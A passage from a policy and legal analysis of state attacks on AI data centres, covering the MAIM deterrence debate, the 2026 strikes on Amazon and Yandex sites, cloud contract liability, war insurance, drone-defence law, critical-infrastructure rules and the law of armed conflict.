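### Leaving sites vulnerable or making them resilient

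People who want MAIM to work have a reason to oppose some protective measures. Delaney lists policies that would suit them, without endorsing them himself:

- Governments could have data centres built in remote places, away from important civilian and military infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.
- Laboratories could stop short of security level 5, RAND's highest, so that rival states could still observe their projects and disrupt them through cyberattacks.
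- Military planners could prepare options for stopping a rival's project, so that leaders who suddenly decided to act would not have to improvise.

The strongest argument for leaving data centres vulnerable is that a state which can't sabotage a rival's AI project might launch a larger attack instead. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

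Mazarr wants the opposite policy. He points out that MAD kept the peace because neither side could destroy the other's ability to respond, so neither gained by striking first. In his view, MAIM reverses this by making a first strike part of the system. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and back the promise with hidden, dispersed and hardened sites and spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

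Mazarr's plan depends partly on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one state complete dominance. If he is wrong and one project suddenly pulls far ahead, other states may break a promise not to attack, and resilient sites would also protect the project those states feared most.

Vulnerable sites are dangerous for ordinary people too. Building a data centre far from a city keeps residents away from an attack, but it doesn't protect the people who depend on the centre's services. Weak security also invites criminals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) explains that laboratories under a threat of sabotage would need security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for foreign states to monitor the laboratories and interfere. This seems hard to achieve, since a gap that a spy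 uses may also be open to a criminal. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high, though they expect slower AI development and less misuse than if governments leave companies mostly alone.

Remote locations could appeal to both sides of the debate, because they reduce casualties whether or not the site is hardened. But the prospect of few deaths, like replaceable machines, could also make an attack more tempting.

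States might even agree to stay vulnerable. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states could deliberately keep their computing in a few places and tell each other how much they have and what it is doing. Inspectors could check this for buildings and large numbers of chips, but they couldn't check that a laboratory had no backup, because a 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on one large hard drive. A rival therefore has to assume that a backup exists, so MAIM would have to rely on the loss of machines.

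For the same reason, an owner would do little for peace by giving up its remote backups. It would lose more in fires and accidents, and its rivals could not confirm that the backups were gone. Whether to protect the machines themselves by burying or dispersing them is a harder choice. People who fear that one state will suddenly try to dominate the others have reason to want the machines left exposed, while those who fear a mistaken first strike have reason to want them protected.

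### What the 2026 strikes can show

The strikes on Amazon and Yandex are poor tests of MAIM because neither targeted a training run that could produce a world-leading model. Yandex did train models on its supercomputers, but these were small and old by 2026 standards, and no attacker said it was trying to stop a superintelligence.

The strikes support part of the second premise, because drones reached large data centres and stopped them from working. But the attackers were within drone range, so the strikes are weak evidence that China or the United States could disable many sites across an ocean. Both attackers were also already at war, so their decisions don't show whether a state at peace would risk starting a war over an AI project.

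Evidence on the third premise is also thin. Yandex hasn't said how much training it lost while its supercomputers were offline, or how late its next model will be. After the Gulf strikes, customers with distant copies could resume work, but ordinary cloud customers need far fewer machines than a large training run does.

Clancy and Naugle describe the nearest thing to a test, Iran's threat against Stargate UAE. Construction continued, and officials began to consider dispersed and underground sites for the later phases. Critics of MAIM would expect planners to respond this way, by protecting the project rather than giving it up. But Iran made the threat during a war and had already shown that it could hit data centres in the UAE. A government that received a private warning in peacetime, with an offer of mutual limits, might respond differently.

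## Who bears the loss and what the law allows

Companies decide how well to protect most data centres against attacks that governments order. They mainly consider their own losses, but much of the damage from losing a site falls on their customers and on people who have no contract with them.

### Why a provider may protect too little

Suppose a successful strike on a cloud provider's site would cost the provider $1 billion, its customers $2 billion and other people $1 billion. The provider could spend $25 million a year to lower the yearly chance of such a strike by one percentage point. This would save everyone combined an average of $40 million a year, but the provider's share would be $10 million, so it has no financial reason to pay.

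Customers could pay for the extra protection through higher prices, but they rarely know how well a provider protects its sites. People who have no contract with the provider have even less influence. After the March strikes on Amazon, Careem, the Gulf's leading taxi and delivery platform, needed 48 hours to restore its services fully, according to Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*. When Yandex's sites failed, the pizza chain Dodo could not take orders, as UA.News reported. A CNews employee found that his gym no longer accepted QR codes at the door. Most of the passengers, diners and gym members had no contract covering such a failure with the cloud provider.

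Leaving some of the risk with customers is still sensible, because they know which of their files are irreplaceable and can copy them cheaply. If the provider paid for all lost data, careful customers would pay higher prices to cover the careless ones. These are good reasons to make customers responsible for backups, but customers can't reinforce a provider's roof or move its zones further apart.

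### What the contracts promise

The customer agreement of AWS (2026), in its version of 1 June, leaves most of the loss with the customer:

- Customers are responsible for backing up their own content.
- Neither side owes the other anything for lost profits or the value of the customer's content.
- Any remaining liability can't exceed what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.
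- Neither side is liable for a failure that results from war, although payments remain due.

A customer who pays $10,000 a month and loses data worth $5 million could therefore claim at most $120,000, but would probably get nothing, because the agreement excludes the value of the data and excuses failures caused by war. For customers in the European Union, these limits don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Courts can also reject a provider's reading of its contract, as the French court did after the Strasbourg fire.

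AWS also promises not to move content out of the regions a customer has chosen, unless the law requires it. The promise helps customers comply with data-residency rules. But if the same term applied in March, Amazon couldn't copy its Bahrain customers' data abroad itself during the weeks when that was still possible, and had to persuade them to do it.

Amazon treated its Gulf customers better than these terms required. It waived all March usage charges in both regions, according to Network World's *Amazon waives entire month’s AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026), and later suspended billing. *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026), a news article reposted on a blog, reports an estimated cost of $150 million for the March waiver. But waiving a bill doesn't replace lost data, and customers can't count on similar relief next time.

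On 10 October, two days after the strike on Sasovo and a few hours before the one on Vladimir, Yandex added a section on force majeure to its user agreement. Force majeure is the legal term for events beyond a party's control that excuse it from its obligations. Yandex's list includes drone and missile attacks, explosions and major power failures with external causes. The previous version of the agreement, from September 2025, had no such section, according to The Insider. Yandex said it was only standardising terms that already applied to many of its services, and that the change did not alter existing legal mechanisms.

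Yandex is partly right, because Russia's civil code already excuses failures caused by force majeure. Naming drones as force majeure mainly spares the company from having to argue that they count. Yuri Mirzoev, a lawyer cited by the Russian technology site AppleInsider.ru, says a company must still show it took reasonable precautions. A court could therefore ask why Yandex had not prepared for an obvious threat.

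Other Russian companies had acted earlier. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Market Limits Liability for Drone Attacks After Wildberries Strikes* (2026) reports that the online marketplaces Ozon and Wildberries changed their terms in July, before drones set fire to two Wildberries warehouses on 18 July. Yandex's own marketplace followed two days after the fires and also dropped its duty to notify sellers immediately of such an event.

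### War insurance

Most commercial property policies on the standard American and London forms exclude war, according to Hart Energy (2026). Insurers have good reason to exclude it, since a single war can produce claims from every site in a region. Owners who want war cover have to buy a separate policy from specialist insurers.

That cover became very expensive in the Gulf. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Hoffman (2026), *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, said that $100 million of cover cost $250,000 a year (0.25 per cent of the insured amount) before the war and $5 million (5 per cent) by the start of April. The most a developer could buy for one data centre fell from $3 billion to about $100 million, which is about 0.3 per cent of the cost of Stargate UAE's first phase. These are one broker's figures from the middle of a war, so later prices may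 be quite different.

Even a war insurance policy may not cover an attack on a data centre. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) advises owners to check whether their policy excludes certain countries or conflicts between states, and on what terms the insurer can cancel it. McGuireWoods, in *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026), expects disputes when an attack damages a power plant or pipeline but leaves the data centre itself intact. In Russia, where drone attacks cost businesses about 200 billion roubles in the first half of 2026, insurers may also refuse claims, according to Belskiy Partners' *Drone Attacks on Commercial & Industrial Facilities*.

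Premiums could nevertheless encourage owners to disperse or harden their sites. An insurer has to cover its average loss and also keep money ready for a very bad year. A simplified premium is:

premium = average yearly loss + r × largest likely loss in a year

Here r is the yearly cost of keeping that money available, assumed to be 10 per cent in the table. Every site has a 2 per cent chance of an attack each year, and the total insured value is always $1 billion.

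| Arrangement | Average loss | Largest likely loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | $20 million | $1 billion | $120 million |
| One site, with walls that limit the damage to half of it | $10 million | $500 million | $60 million |
| Ten distant sites, of which an attacker can destroy three | $20 million | $300 million | $50 million |
| Ten sites, all within reach of one attack | $20 million | $1 billion | $120 million |

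Dispersal more than halves the premium even though it leaves the average loss unchanged, but only if one attack can't destroy all the sites.

Lenders may weaken this incentive. They ask for insurance up to the full construction cost, even when the largest probable loss is much smaller, according to Middle East Insurance Review. An owner with well-separated buildings may therefore have to buy more cover than it needs. Property insurance also gives an owner little reason to improve customers' backups, because it covers the building and not the customers' files.

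### Who may stop a drone

In the United States, the owner of a data centre generally can't legally shoot down a drone above it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying one is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Communications law forbids private parties from jamming a drone's radio signals, and taking control of a drone by radio may break computer-crime or wiretapping laws.

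Congress has given the power to stop drones to public bodies. The defence and energy departments can protect certain sites of their own, and a 2018 law gave the justice and homeland security departments powers to counter specified drone threats. In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the yearly defence bill, extended such powers to trained state and local police, but not to private guards. Operators should check whether the law has changed since then before they buy equipment that can do more than detect drones.

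These limits protect other people. A drone that a guard shoots down may fall on a road, a jammer can disrupt aircraft and emergency radios, and the drone may belong to a harmless hobbyist. But there is little time for a lawful response. A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour covers 3 kilometres in one minute, so police who have to drive to the site will arrive too late. An operator can agree on procedures with the police in advance, and should take legal advice before using sensors that read a drone's radio signals.

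Who pays to defend a site is a separate question from whether the law allows its defence. Russia has spread the cost of air defence over companies and regional governments. Prokopenko (2026), in *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab*, compares this to an unregistered tax on revenue. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds no legal framework that defines what protection the American government owes American-linked sites abroad, or who is liable if a war disrupts them.

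### Data centres as critical infrastructure

Governments call a system critical infrastructure when its failure would seriously harm the public. The requirements this places on owners vary by country.

| Place | Status of data centres | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No sector of their own; they fall under several existing ones | No general federal minimum for physical security |
| European Union | Commercial data centre and cloud services are part of a highly critical sector | Risk management, including backups and recovery, and reports of serious incidents |
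| United Kingdom | Critical national infrastructure since 2024 | None from the label alone; a bill would add some |

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead agency. Data centres have no sector of their own, so no single agency is responsible for them, according to the American Security Project. Existing sectors cover many data centres, and only in that sense has the United States formally designated them as critical infrastructure, as Leeds Beckett University (2026) writes. Services for federal agencies must meet federal security rules. For other sites, no federal rule requires background checks on staff, and the owners largely set the standards themselves. At the end of April the government had given no sign of wanting new requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).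 The NIST draft discussed earlier contains only recommendations.

The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the 17th US critical infrastructure sector, with minimum standards and mandatory incident reports. The reports would help show how common intrusions are, which nobody knows now because owners rarely disclose them.

The EU's main law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, requires medium-sized and large providers to protect their systems against all hazards, including physical ones. They must give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The maximum fine for large providers must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the directive's definition of a data centre service excludes data centres that a company owns and uses only for itself. A laboratory that trains models in its own building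 might therefore be exempt from these duties for that site, unless another part of the law covers the company. A separate EU directive on the physical resilience of critical entities exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties, since NIS2 already covers it.

Britain's designation gives data centres government support in emergencies but imposes no legal duties on them. A bill introduced in November 2025 would regulate commercial data centres from 1 megawatt and those that companies run for their own use from 10 megawatts. The 10-megawatt threshold would cover a large AI laboratory's own training site, which the EU definition may miss. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government still described Britain as considering such rules.

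None of these laws requires an owner to build a site that can withstand a missile. They probably help most against a military attack by making providers plan for recovery.

### When a data centre becomes a military target

The law of armed conflict protects civilian objects from attack but allows attacks on military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes a two-part test for whether a building like a data centre is a military objective. The site must make an effective contribution to military action, usually through its present or planned use. Destroying it must also offer the attacker a definite military advantage at that time.

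A data centre that processes intelligence or runs AI for choosing targets would pass the first part of the test, but one that only stores park rangers' personnel records would not. The building itself must serve the military, so it isn't enough that its owner has a contract with an army, or that a model the army now uses elsewhere was once trained there.

Many sites do both military and civilian work. Under the prevailing view, any qualifying military use makes the whole building a military objective. The attacker must still obey the **proportionality rule**, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Just Security describes two views of what to count:

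- The United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian parts of a building that is itself a military objective, at least if the attacker can't strike one part alone.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count civilian servers inside the building and require feasible steps to spare them.

On both views, the attacker must count injuries to technicians and damage to nearby homes. It must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths after a hospital loses a vital service. Inconvenience, such as trouble reaching a bank account, doesn't count. The attacker may know very little about which services depend on a site, so the rule protects people less than it seems to.

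*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), states that backups should not affect whether destroying a site offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that a site with copies elsewhere can still be a lawful target, but adds that the advantage is then smaller, so a smaller amount of civilian harm would be enough to make the attack disproportionate. Civilian backups could make an attack easier to justify as proportionate, because they reduce the harm an attacker expects to cause.

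States must also take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians. An army could use separate data centres, or at least keep its work away from buildings that serve hospitals and banks. UNIDIR considers it unsettled whether the law requires full physical separation. Separation is still a sensible precaution for a cloud provider, because one military customer can expose everyone else in the building to attack.

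The digital rights organisation SMEX holds that data centres should never be lawful targets. Armies are unlikely to accept that. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin trace attacks on such dual-use objects to the American-led bombing of Iraq's electricity system in 1991.

### Iran's stated reason

Iran said it struck the data centre in Bahrain to identify the site's role in supporting enemy forces. Taken literally, that reason fails the legal test, because an attacker has to establish a site's military use before the attack and, under the prevailing view, must treat the site as civilian if its use is in doubt.

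Iran may have meant that it already believed American forces were using the site, in which case the answer depends on what it knew. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds that the public record doesn't settle the question. American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on American bases, which makes storage in Bahrain less likely. But an army that needs fast answers from AI has a reason to use computers nearby.

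RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris, as do Clancy and Naugle, so Iran may not have aimed at the data centre. If it was aiming at something else, the lawfulness of the attack depends on that target, and the damage to the data centre counts in judging whether the attack was proportionate.

Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian attacks on data centres likely war crimes. Just Security considers a definitive judgement impossible without more public information, which is the sounder view. Iran's published reason does not justify the strike, but a lawful justification may still have existed.

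Ownership would not be a sufficient reason to attack a site either. On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept (2026). Each site would need its own assessment. The same applies to Ukraine's strikes on Yandex. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation alone can't justify the strikes. Russia claims that the site in Dnipro processed military intelligence, which would make it a military objective if true.

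### Whether data are an object

The rules above protect civilian "objects". Servers are clearly objects, but lawyers disagree about whether the data on them is too. The dispute matters most for a cyberattack that erases files and leaves the machines intact. In a physical attack, it affects how much civilian harm the attacker has to count.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that data are not objects. They relied on the ordinary meaning of the word "object" and on an ICRC commentary that describes an object as visible and tangible. Israel's government takes the same view. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, has also argued that treating every civilian file as a protected object would forbid too much, because altering a line of propaganda on a civilian website could then count as an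 unlawful attack.

The other side argues from the law's purpose, which is to spare civilians. Deleting a country's social security or medical records could hurt people more than destroying an office building, so the ICRC finds it hard to accept that the law would protect paper files but not digital ones. France considers civilian content such as bank and medical data to be protected. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák points out that the French text of the treaty uses *biens*, a word for property that can include intangible things.

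Some of the Tallinn experts proposed a compromise in which the law would protect essential civilian data whether or not data count as objects. This would protect medical records without making every change to a web page a violation. But states have not agreed on this rule or on which data are essential.

Suppose two servers worth $100,000 hold the only copy of a city's land register. An attacker who destroys them has to count the loss of the servers and any physical harm that foreseeably follows. If data are objects, the attacker also has to count the loss of the register. With a copy in another country, the city could restore the register whether or not data are objects.
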